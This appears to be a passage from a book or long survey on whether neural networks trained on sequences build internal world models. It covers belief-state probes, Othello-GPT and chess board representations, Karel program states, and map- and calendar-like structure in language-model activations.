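In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) used interventions to test whether networks use their belief states. They trained transformers on sequences from two machines, each taking the other's output as its input. One machine was a version of Mess3, and the other had two hidden states. The researchers proved that an observer of such a pair can keep a separate belief state for each machine, without needing a probability for every combination of their states. After training, linear probes recovered both belief states with an *R*² of at least 0.992.

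The researchers then took a belief state for one machine from a different sequence and wrote it into the activations at the last token, leaving the belief state for the other machine alone. For each edit they calculated what an ideal observer with this mixed pair of belief states would predict, and used that as the target. They measured the distance *D* between two predictions by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. The share of the gap that an edit closed was

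1 − *D*(edited output, target) / *D*(original output, target).

The edits closed about 98% of the gap. The researchers also inserted blends of the old and new belief states, including many that no actual sequence would produce. The output followed the blend, and these edits closed between 81% and 99% of the gap. A store of memorised answers would have no entry for a belief state that never occurs, so this result is hard to explain as lookup.

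The probe scores are less informative than they look, because in a version with the machines' roles swapped, probes already reached an *R*² of at least 0.83 on the untrained network. Some of the directions the probes found also had little effect on the output, and patching worked only after the researchers fitted a separate map from belief states to activations. The edits were much less reliable when one of the machines was a type called the simple nonunifilar source. In one such case the edit left the output farther from the target than it was without the edit, and Ehrlich and colleagues don't know why. They made their edits in the last layer, at the last token, where an edit can affect only the next prediction. The experiment therefore shows that the network converts belief states into predictions, but not that it carries them forward from one token to the next.

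Shai and colleagues acknowledge that for natural language, or even a realistic board game, the full belief state would need more numbers than a network has activations, so a network would have to compress it. One way is to keep a separate belief state for each part of the system. For three agents passing messages in a ring, a joint belief state takes 728 numbers and separate ones take 24, and the trained networks' activations were about as compact as the separate ones. But this saving depends on the network receiving every part's output. In another system, when Ehrlich and colleagues hid one machine's tokens, the ideal belief state grew from 8 dimensions to about 22, and the networks' activations also spread over more dimensions. Text leaves out most of what happens in the world, so a language model probably can't separate its beliefs this neatly.

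### A theorem about agents

A theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, is often taken to support the same conclusion. It concerns agents that see the current state of their environment at each step and take an action, after which the environment moves to a new state with some probability. Richens and colleagues define a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities. They prove that anyone could work out such estimates from the choices of an agent that is good enough at reaching a wide range of goals.

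The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability *p*. The agent can succeed in one of two ways: the door opens at most *k* times in *n* presses, or it opens more than *k* times. It has to commit to one of them with its first action. A competent agent commits to the likelier one, so its choice switches when *k* is close to *np*, and the switching point reveals *p*. If the agent can handle goals with up to *n* successive parts, and its chance of success is never less than 1 − δ times the best possible, the error in the estimate is at most

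√[ 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

With *p* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.07 for *n* = 101 but 0.37 for *n* = 5, so it is informative only for agents that can pursue long goals.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and chooses without randomness. In simulations, the method still gave fairly accurate estimates when agents violated the competence assumption by failing completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average.

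A text predictor doesn't fit this description because it has no goals of the required kind. The description also assumes an agent that sees the whole state, which leaves no hidden states to track. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of the state, but the goals still refer to the true states. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, even an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. Next-token loss resembles this case because it depends only on the tokens.

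The theorem also gives little information about what happens inside the agent. Richens and colleagues recover the world model from the agent's choices and don't claim that the agent uses it to plan. They show that a good but imperfect agent can lack information about rare transitions, and that an agent whose goals all concern only the next state needs no world model. The result is more relevant to language models trained further to act as agents on long tasks than to models that have only been pretrained.

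### From optimal predictors to trained ones

The argument from belief states describes an ideal predictor, and it applies less directly to transformers than to recurrent networks. A recurrent network has access to the past only through the numbers it carries over from the previous step, so if it predicts as well as possible, those numbers must contain everything relevant to the future. A transformer can look back at the earlier tokens. Shai and colleagues call the implication for transformers "much less obvious" and hypothesize that transformers also hold this information, spread across their layers.

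*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) gives a simple counterexample to a stronger version of the claim. Suppose the only texts are ACA and BCB, and they are equally common. The second letter is always C, so a network can predict it perfectly even if its final-layer activations are identical for A and B. It can then predict the third letter by attending to the first. Its loss is as low as possible at every position, yet after one letter its final activations contain no information about how the text will end. The early layers still distinguish A from B, so the example is compatible with Shai and colleagues' hypothesis, but at that point the network may represent only the letter it has just read.

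Rereading is also enough for the zero-one-random process. Only six strings of three tokens can occur in it, and each one determines which state the machine is in, so a table with six entries can predict perfectly without carrying anything forward. No fixed number of recent tokens is quite enough for Mess3 or random-random-XOR. But Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that predicts random-random-XOR perfectly without representing belief states linearly. The trained networks therefore didn't have to represent belief states linearly to predict well, so the finding that they did is evidence about the effects of training.

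Other training runs have produced models that use a simpler method than tracking a belief state. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, trained a one-layer transformer on a process with three hidden states. The model attended mostly to a few recent tokens, and its output weights nearly matched those of the best predictor that takes a weighted sum of the last eight. They chose the smallest network that could do the task, which may have left little room for anything else. If the hidden state changes quickly, old tokens carry little information about it, so a weighted sum of recent tokens may also come close to the ideal belief state.

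Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that transformers have no inherent incentive to compress the past into a compact state, because they can look back at earlier tokens. They added a second training task, predicting the network's next final-layer activations from only its current ones and the next token. They proved that a network doing both tasks perfectly must hold a belief state in those activations. Their networks also did better at planning and reasoning than networks trained only on next-token prediction, which suggests that ordinary training had left out something useful.

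Training can also miss a solution that would lower the loss. *The Belief State Transformer* describes a path-finding task in which several arms lead away from a starting point. The network receives a list of connections, the start and the goal, and has to write out the path. During training it is always given the correct path so far, so after the first step it can find each next point by looking up the previous one in the list. Networks trained on next-token prediction learned this shortcut, but it didn't help them choose the right arm at the start. Once they had learned it, the remaining training signal was too weak to teach them that choice. They picked an arm at random, whereas an ideal predictor would have worked out which one led to the goal. With five arms, they succeeded at most a fifth of the time.

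### Evidence from full-sized language models

Balcells and colleagues looked for belief states in six pretrained language models with up to about nine billion parameters. Each prompt was a sequence of 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models. They had designed most of these processes for the study, so the language models had to work out each one from the prompt. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99. In two of the four families of processes, the activations consistently contained more information about the belief state than next-token probabilities could supply. Writing a different belief state into the activations for the last ten tokens moved the model's predictions towards the ones implied by that state, while writing in a random belief state did not.

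The same models predicted much less well than these scores might suggest. In each family, Qwen3.5-9B, the model Balcells and colleagues describe in most detail, was typically only as accurate as a predictor that knows the process but sees just the last three to five tokens. Probes also did surprisingly well on control sequences in which each token depended at most on the one before it, so much of a high score can come from very recent tokens. The researchers leave open whether the additional information in the belief state affects any prediction beyond the next token.

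Dai and colleagues compared 12 pretrained language models with several known prediction methods on 75 hidden Markov models. The language models' predictions generally approached the best possible predictions as the prompt grew longer, but no single method matched them in every setting. Some of the relevant information was present in early layers, but the later layers did not use it.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) used text closer to ordinary writing, with a hidden variable that moved among eight states over the course of the text. The best layer of a model trained on this text predicted the belief state with an *R*² of 0.49. A probe picked the true state for 57.7% of tokens, while an ideal observer would have picked it for 76.2%. The model had learned a good deal about the hidden variable, but its representation was noisier than the theory's ideal.

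### Rare distinctions and hidden states that are not in the world

We would expect part of the shortfall from the loss itself. Learning a distinction lowers the average loss by the reduction each time it matters multiplied by how often it matters. Suppose medical knowledge would raise the probability of the right word from 0.2 to 0.6 in cases like the ammonia report. That lowers the loss by ln 3, or about 1.10, on each such word. If one token in ten million is such a word (an invented figure), the average loss falls by only about 0.00000011. The network has a limited number of parameters, and using them to learn almost any common habit of writing would reduce the loss more. But a training run of 15 trillion tokens would contain 1.5 million such words, which is plenty to learn from if the network has room. Larger networks are therefore more likely to keep rare distinctions, but the theory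 doesn't predict which ones any particular network will keep.

Even an ideal predictor would track the hidden states of whatever produces the text, which can differ from the states of the world. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce exactly the same sequences. A network can therefore learn from text only the distinctions that affect what people write. If doctors write "elevated" for a whole range of ammonia levels and never write anything else that depends on the exact figure, the best possible predictor does not need to represent that figure. If a laboratory error goes unnoticed, the predictor should predict the word that fits the faulty result. It should also track facts unrelated to the patient, such as which hospital's template the doctor is using.

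How much a model can learn about the world by predicting text depends on how closely the text follows the world. Records of board games are especially useful because the position on the board determines which moves are legal next.

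## Do models trained only on game moves or program text represent the states behind them?

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed chess as a test of whether language models track the situation behind a text, because a list of moves determines the position without stating it. Its models predicted legal moves well, and their responses to simple prompts suggested that they were tracking the pieces, but the study did not look for a representation of the board inside the network. Kenneth Li and colleagues looked for one in *Emergent World Representations*, using the simpler game of Othello.

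### Learning Othello from lists of moves

Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. A move is legal only if the new disc traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The player then flips the trapped discs. One move can flip many discs, and a disc may change colour several times in a game.

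In this example, letters name the rows and numbers name the columns. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and E5 and turns it black. White replies with E6, which traps the black disc on E5 between E4 and E6 and turns it white. The transcript is now "C5 E6", and the diagram below shows the position, with B for black, W for white and a star on each square where Black can now move.

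| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | | | B | | |
| D | | B | B | | |
| E | | W | W | W | |
| F | * | * | * | * | * |

Li and colleagues generated 20 million Othello games by choosing random legal moves, then trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move. Each of the 60 playable squares had its own token. The tokens did not indicate which squares were neighbours or that there was a board.

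The trained network's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained network. For a second network, trained on about 140,000 games between expert players, the rate was 5.17%.

Memorised games are an unlikely explanation, since *Learning to Play Othello with Deep Neural Networks* (2017) puts the number of legal positions at about 10²⁸ and the size of the full game tree at about 10⁵⁸. Li and colleagues tested this explanation by training another network on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of the tree, but the network's error rate on games it had not seen was only 0.02%. The result is strong evidence against stored sequences, but not against narrow rules. Games with the other three openings go on to fill the same squares, so a network could still learn a separate rule for each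 part of the board.

### Finding and editing the board

Li and colleagues next trained probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% at the network's seventh layer, compared with 26.2% on the untrained network.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, raises a common objection to nonlinear probes, that the probe might have computed the board state itself. Comparison with an untrained network only partly addresses this, because training could have made the record of moves easier for the probe to use without the network working out any flips.

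The interventions are harder to explain this way. The researchers chose a square and adjusted the activations at the latest move until the probe's output for that square switched to the opposite colour. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because those layers also use unedited activations from earlier in the game. In one example, the next layer restored the disc's original colour after the first edit, and the change lasted only after further edits.

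In the position above, suppose an edit turns D5 from black to white. Black can no longer play F3 or F7, because both moves needed a black disc on D5 at the far end of the line. D6 becomes legal, because a black disc there would now trap the white disc on D5 against the black disc on D4. F4, F5 and F6 stay legal. No real game can produce this board, since the only way to fill these six squares is to play C5 and then E6, which leaves D5 black.

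The researchers scored each edit by counting the legal moves on the edited board, taking that many of the network's top predictions, and adding the number of illegal moves included to the number of legal moves missed. The edited board in the example has four legal moves. If the edit had no effect on the network, its top four predictions would be four of the original five legal moves, giving two or four errors.

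They made 1,000 edits that led to reachable boards and 1,000 that led to boards no legal game can reach. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 to 0.12 on the reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 on the unreachable ones. The baseline was no edit rather than a random edit of the same size, but a random edit is very unlikely to produce almost exactly the right set of moves. The success on unreachable boards is also hard to explain as lookup.

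### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT encodes discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. The earlier linear probes failed because they were trained to predict black or white, though their failure had suggested that the network encoded the board in a complicated way. Four squares from the example show the difference between the two encodings.

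| Square | After C5, White to move | After E6, Black to move |
|---|---|---|
| D4 | black, yours | black, mine |
| D5 | black, yours | black, mine |
| E4 | white, mine | white, yours |
| E5 | black, yours | white, yours |

The disc on D4 keeps its colour, but its label changes because it is now Black's turn. White has just flipped the disc on E5, so its colour changes and its label stays the same. A probe needs both the label and the turn to recover a disc's colour, because "mine" means black on Black's turns and white on White's. A probe with a hidden layer can combine them, but a linear probe computes only a weighted sum, which cannot. A linear probe for colour would therefore fail even on a network that recorded "mine" and "yours" perfectly.

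The relative coding also suits the task because a single rule, that a move must trap "yours" discs against a "mine" disc, covers both players, whereas coding by colour would require separate rules for Black and White. Some of the network's attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens, do so only from every second move, which keeps the two players' moves separate.

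With the new labels, linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with 75.0% for linear probes of colour. Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game is 61.8% accurate. Linear probes on untrained networks were about 35% accurate in this study and 73% in the earlier one, both far below 99.6%. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) tested a port of the same network on 58,000 positions and found accuracies of 99.4% to 99.5% in its upper layers.

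Nanda and colleagues could also change a disc from "yours" to "mine" in the model's representation of the board by adding the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at every layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, a slightly better result than that of the original study's more elaborate method. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, also achieved nearly perfect edits with linear directions.

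Another linear variable in the network marks the discs that the latest move flipped. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of those discs moved the network's predictions towards those for a board where that disc had not flipped, and the average number of errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49. This edit was less precise than rewriting the disc's owner, but it shows that the network also uses information about how the board has changed.

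### How much of the board is visible without flips?

A predictor can get much of an Othello board right from the move list without working out any flips. Garg measured how much with baselines that used three increasingly detailed summaries of the moves. The first used only the square's position and the move number, and its accuracy was 0.62, compared with 0.46 for always giving the most common answer. Adding information about the last few moves raised accuracy to 0.66, and adding who had placed a disc on each square and how long ago raised it to 0.80.

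The third summary amounts to the board as it would look if discs were never flipped. In the example, it would wrongly show a white disc on D5 and a black one on E5. Most of its success comes from empty squares, which are easy. On occupied squares, it was right only 64% of the time.

Garg's linear probe for black, white and empty scored 0.74, below this floor, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network computes flips. The ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. The nonlinear probe scored 0.89 and recovered 45% of the headroom, a more modest result than the original error rates suggest. In the "mine" and "theirs" coding, the floor was 0.81, and the linear probe scored 0.99 and recovered 92% of the headroom. These shares are probably underestimates, because Garg trained the probes on only about 4,700 positions for each square.

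The linear result is therefore the main evidence in the Othello case. A weighted sum can do little to work out flips by itself, and a record of who placed each disc scores well below the probe. Garg notes that adding rough rules of thumb for flipping would raise the floor and reduce the share of the headroom that the probe recovers. This matters because the network itself may use such rules.

### Other networks and other games

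Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. With the full set of random games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models produced two moves in a row, their error rates were between 2.8% and 6.2%. With only 2,000 random games, the error rates for a single move ranged from 34% to 77%. Earlier training on ordinary language often made the models worse at the game.

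They also looked for a linear map from one model's internal activations to another's, and the aligned activations had similarity scores between 69% and 97%. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. It is weaker in one respect, because it compares the models only with each other and not with the true board. Two models that had learned the same shortcut would also align. These models had trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still chose illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time.

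Random games are also unusually good training data, because they cover the board evenly and contain no strategy. The linear methods had worked poorly on the Othello network trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that there had been too few human games, and trained networks to predict the transcripts of 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess, one character at a time. The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 of its games, every one differed from all the training games by the tenth turn.

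Linear probes identified the contents of each square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network. Karvonen then subtracted the representation of a piece the network was about to move from its activations, without changing the transcript. Judged against a board without that piece, 92% of the network's moves were legal after the edit, compared with about 41% before it, when the network mostly failed by trying to move the missing piece.

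A narrow effect, such as suppressing every move by that one piece, could explain much of this improvement. But the edit also lowered the network's rate of legal moves on the real board from 99.9% to 85.4%. Karvonen attributes these errors to other pieces moving into the square that the edit had emptied. The edit therefore affected more than the deleted piece. It also changed more than the one square, because it blurred the network's record of nearby pawns.

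In human games, the players' skill is another latent variable. A linear probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. Karvonen added a "high skill" direction to the activations while the network played against a chess program from positions reached by 20 random moves, and the network's win rate rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. One possible explanation is that the network normally treats random opening moves as a sign of weak players and therefore predicts weak moves. From the usual starting position, the same edit raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%. Skill resembles the hidden causes of ordinary text more closely than board position does, because the moves give evidence of skill without determining it.

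The evidence from checkers is weaker. Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024), in *CheckersGPT*, found that linear probes recovered the board state better from trained networks than from untrained ones, and better from deeper networks than from shallow ones. Probes did about as well on a network trained on random games as on one trained on human games. The network trained on random games still produced very few valid game transcripts, so a recoverable board state is evidently not enough for legal play. Joshi and colleagues made no interventions and describe their evidence as a weak signal.

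### A board built from narrow rules

None of these results shows how a network works out the board. A person would start from the previous position, add the new disc and flip the discs it traps. A transformer cannot easily do this, because each layer can use only what lower layers computed at earlier moves, not the finished board from the top layer. Nanda and colleagues note that updating the board move by move would take about 60 layers, one for each move in the longest game, and Othello-GPT has eight.

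Researchers who examined the network's components in 2024 found that it seems to rely on many narrow rules instead. One neuron, for example, implements roughly this rule: if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule does not apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It is also sometimes wrong, because it can fire when B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and later layers then correct the mistake.

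The network also seems to work out legal moves from the board piecemeal. In total, 1,036 patterns of discs can each make a particular move legal. The researchers found 610 neurons that each respond almost exactly to a group of patterns permitting one move. Neurons in three of the middle layers covered about 75% of the patterns. Other neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played, which helps because corners and edges are rarely available early on. The researchers' best guess was that the network does not also contain a single compact procedure, but they could not rule one out.

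A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggests that such a collection of rules may be close to the best this type of network can do. If so, the rules reflect the limits of an eight-layer network as much as a failure to learn the game.

A board assembled in this way still counts as a representation if the rules write to a common record that the rest of the network then uses, just as a map compiled from hundreds of separate measurements is still a map. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its board and then using it to predict legal moves. The board also meets the conditions for a representation set out earlier. It carries information about the position, edits show that the network uses it, and it can be wrong, as when the A4 rule misfires.

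The local-rules reading of Othello-GPT appears to be largely right about the narrow rules but wrong that no coherent representation lies behind them. If each rule led straight from a few recent moves to one prediction, editing the activations to change a single disc should not remove F3 and F7 from the predicted moves and add D6 all at once. The edits usually changed the whole set of legal moves correctly, including on boards that no legal game could reach.

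The network does not always need the full board, however. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which a probe could read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which the network's predictions were correct. From about move 30, the predictions were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. With few empty squares left, simple cues may be enough to identify the legal moves. The network still used its representation of the board late in the game, since editing it after move 30 reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network can reach the same prediction in several ways, some of which do not use the board.

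It is also unclear how far the network represents the 64 squares as a single board. A separate probe for each square could succeed even if the network stored 64 unrelated facts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) cites preliminary evidence that the network's internal arrangement mirrors the board's layout. Li and colleagues found a rough grid when they plotted their probes' weights, but probes on an untrained network gave a jumbled version of the same grid, so the layout alone is weak evidence. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) notes that squares and colours are distinct concepts and that separate probes cannot show this. It reports that the separate directions share a structure.

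A world model, as defined above, also has to include how the states change. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that the network learns an internal model of both the board and the rules, but the evidence for the board is much better. The A4 rule works in one place, while a general rule for trapping discs would work anywhere. A world model should also be usable for more than one task, which Keyon Vafa and colleagues later tested by retraining networks on new Othello tasks.

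### Programs and the states between their steps

A computer program also has states that its text leaves out. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, studied a simple teaching language called Karel, in which a robot on an 8 × 8 grid can move forward, turn left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. Each training text gave five pairs of grids, showing the world before and after a program ran, followed by the program. The training texts never showed the grids between instructions.

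They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on 500,000 of these texts. Given five new pairs of grids, it wrote a program that worked for all of them 92.4% of the time. The training programs had at least six instructions, but the tests included shorter programs, which the network could not have recalled whole from its training data.

As the network wrote each instruction, probes predicted the robot's position at that point, the direction it would face, and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The combined score for the three was 63.2% for a linear probe and 82.3% for a probe with two hidden layers. Over the second half of training, the scores rose closely in step with the network's ability to write correct programs (*R*² of 0.90 for the linear probe).

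Probes with hidden layers could have learned to run the programs on their own. Even if the activations held only the starting grid and the instructions so far, a probe trained on the correct positions might learn what each instruction does. Jin and Rinard tested this by giving the instructions new meanings. They kept the network's activations, recalculated where the robot would be under the new meanings, and trained new probes to predict those positions. A control task with random labels would not have tested this, because random labels give the instructions no consistent meaning for a probe to learn.

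Suppose a robot facing east runs the program "move, turn right, move". Under the real meanings, it moves one square east, turns south and moves one square south. In the "flip" version, left and right are swapped, so after the first move it turns north and moves one square north. In the "adversarial" version, every instruction has a new meaning. "Move" means turn left and "turn right" means move forward, so the robot turns north, moves one square north and turns west. If the activations held only a list of instructions, probes should learn all three versions about equally well.

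| Probe | Real meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The scores were lower for both sets of invented meanings, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the network represents some of the program's real meaning. The flip version is the fairer control because it is as complicated as the original. It produced a small difference, only 1.7 points for the strongest probe. One would expect this if the network represents the real positions, since a probe can get the flipped positions from those by reflecting the robot's path. The adversarial version produced larger differences, but it may be harder to learn, because putting down or picking up a marker turns the robot in this version, while normally neither affects its position or direction.

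The prompt also contains the final grids, which are a much better clue to the robot's later positions under the real meanings than under the invented ones. Some of the difference could therefore come from text that the network had merely copied into its activations. The grids might also help explain why probes could partly predict the robot's state two instructions ahead, before the network had written those instructions. The strongest probe scored 77.3%, compared with 75.6% for assuming that the robot's true current state would not change.

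Jin and Rinard changed what the probes had to predict, but did not edit the network's activations. Their results are good evidence that training made the robot's unwritten states easier to read from the activations, by more than the probes' own learning can easily explain. Testing whether the network uses those states to choose its next instruction would require an experiment like the Othello edits. Researchers would edit the activations to represent a different robot position, then check whether the program changes to suit it.

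## Can word co-occurrence alone produce maps and calendars inside a model?

A linear probe can recover the locations of places and the dates of events from a language model trained on ordinary text, even though such text reflects the world much more loosely than game records and Karel programs follow their exact rules. Earlier work found that simple word counts also contain a rough map, which makes this result harder to interpret.

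### Coordinates inside a language model

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places around the world through Meta's Llama-2 language models. They recorded the activations at the last token of each name and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from them. Probes on the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, reached an *R*² of 0.91 on names left out of training. The score was 0.86 for places in the United States and only 0.36 for places in New York City. Similar probes predicted when historical figures died (0.84), when songs, films and books came out (0.89) and when newspaper headlines appeared (0.75). Probes with a hidden layer did hardly any better, so the information was available in linear form.

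A probe can score well even if the model contains no map. Suppose the model only records which country a place is in, with a separate marker for each country and no information about where the countries are. The probe could learn from its training examples that the marker for Peru corresponds to about 10 degrees south and 75 degrees west. It would then put every Peruvian town at that point and still score well on a world map.

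Gurnee and Tegmark raised this objection and tested it by training probes with one country left out. They defined the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Guessing would give 0.5. In the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was missing from the probe's training data. It hardly changed for historical figures whose century was missing (from 0.115 to 0.119), but for places in New York whose borough was missing, it rose from 0.26 to 0.43, close to guessing.

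The probes usually placed a country left out of their training data in roughly the right direction but at the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own map and that the probes memorise how to convert it into latitudes and longitudes. They concede that markers for regions that cross national borders could produce the same result.

### Maps from newspapers

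Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, recovered a rough map without a neural network. They expected writers to mention nearby cities together, so "Memphis" would appear with "Nashville" more often than with "Chicago". They applied latent semantic analysis to articles from three American newspapers, representing each word as 300 numbers computed from the paragraphs it appeared in. This technique gives similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts, even if the words never share a paragraph. A second program then placed 50 large US cities in two dimensions so that cities with similar numbers were close together.

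The correlation between the sheet and the real map was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. Counting how often city names appeared within five words of each other in a trillion-word collection gave 0.32. People did better when 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a blank grid. Their average placements correlated with true longitude at about 0.81 and with true latitude at about 0.83.

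Gurnee and Tegmark describe such correlations as fairly weak, but comparing them with the scores of their own probes is unfair to word counts, because the probes learned from thousands of true coordinates and the program that arranged the cities received none. Without coordinates, the program's map can come out upside down or mirrored, and Louwerse and Zwaan note that their method cannot tell north from south or east from west. The probes could not have oriented whatever map the model had without true coordinates either. Gatti and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, argue that building a geographical map does not strictly require any spatial computation.

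### Why the months form a circle

The strongest statistical account comes from Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They start from word embeddings, simple models such as word2vec that give each word one fixed list of numbers and learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Let *P*ᵢ be the frequency of word *i*, and *P*ᵢⱼ the frequency with which *i* and *j* appear close together. The excess over chance is

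*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ).

This is zero for unrelated words. For words that appear together twice as often as chance would predict, it is about 0.67.

To a good approximation, training a word embedding finds the components, or eigenvectors, of the matrix *M* that have the largest eigenvalues. Each component is a list with one number for each word. Multiplying it by the matrix gives the same list, scaled by a factor called its eigenvalue.

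Suppose the excess for two months depends only on the time between them, so January and February have the same excess as November and December. The figures below are invented.

| Months apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

January's row of the matrix, from January to December, is then 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6. Each later month's row is the previous month's row moved one place to the right. A matrix with this pattern is called circulant, and its components are always waves.

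To see why, number the months from 0 for January to 11 for December, and give month *m* the value cos(30°*m*), which completes one cycle a year. Multiplying by the matrix replaces each month's value with a weighted sum of all twelve. The months *d* places before and after month *m* have equal weights, and their values add up to

cos(30°(*m* + *d*)) + cos(30°(*m* − *d*)) = 2 cos(30°*d*) cos(30°*m*).

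Each pair therefore contributes a multiple of month *m*'s original value, and the multiple is the same for every month. Adding up the contributions gives the eigenvalue:

λ₁ = 1 + 2(0.6 cos 30° + 0.4 cos 60° + 0.2 cos 90° + 0.1 cos 120°) ≈ 2.34.

The wave sin(30°*m*) has the same eigenvalue. Waves with two cycles a year have an eigenvalue of 0.70, and those with more cycles have 0.40 or less. A list that gives every month the same number has a larger eigenvalue, 3.6, but researchers remove it when they subtract the average month before plotting.

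The two leading coordinates of month *m* are therefore the once-a-year waves, scaled by √(2λ₁/12), or about 0.62:

(0.62 cos(30°*m*), 0.62 sin(30°*m*)).

The months are arranged in a circle, with December next to January. January lies at (0.62, 0), February at (0.54, 0.31), April at (0, 0.62) and July at (−0.62, 0). The next two coordinates complete two cycles per year, which bends the circle into a saddle when plotted in three dimensions.

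Years do not wrap around, so by the same reasoning they lie along an open, rippled curve. For places on a map, the leading components are waves that vary slowly across the territory. A linear probe can combine such waves to approximate a straight slope from early to late or west to east, and each extra wave improves the approximation. Karkada and colleagues prove that if the co-occurrence pattern has the assumed form, the probe's squared error falls at least as fast as 1/*r* for a timeline and 1/√*r* for a map, where *r* is the number of components. Gurnee and Tegmark's linear coordinates are therefore what one would expect from pair counts of this kind.

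### How well the theory fits

Karkada and colleagues trained word embeddings on 2.72 billion words of Wikipedia. The months formed a circle and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve, much as predicted. They found the same shapes in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. For US states, they assumed that co-occurrence falls with distance and chose the rate of decline by eye. The predicted slow waves across the country appeared in both the word embeddings and Gemma, but only after they set aside Gemma's strongest component, which reflected whether a state's name had two tokens. They judged most of these comparisons by how the plots looked.

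*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) reports results for the months from a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. A single average for each gap between months explained 87% of the variation in the months' co-occurrence matrix. The predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 means that two directions match exactly, compared with 0.35 when the months' names were shuffled. The two once-a-year waves would have equal eigenvalues if the symmetry were exact, but the measured values were 2.17 and 1.59.

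Some irregularities in these shapes come from what people write rather than from the calendar. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them, and "May" sits off the circle of months in the word embeddings because it is also a common verb.

### Chords and the night sky

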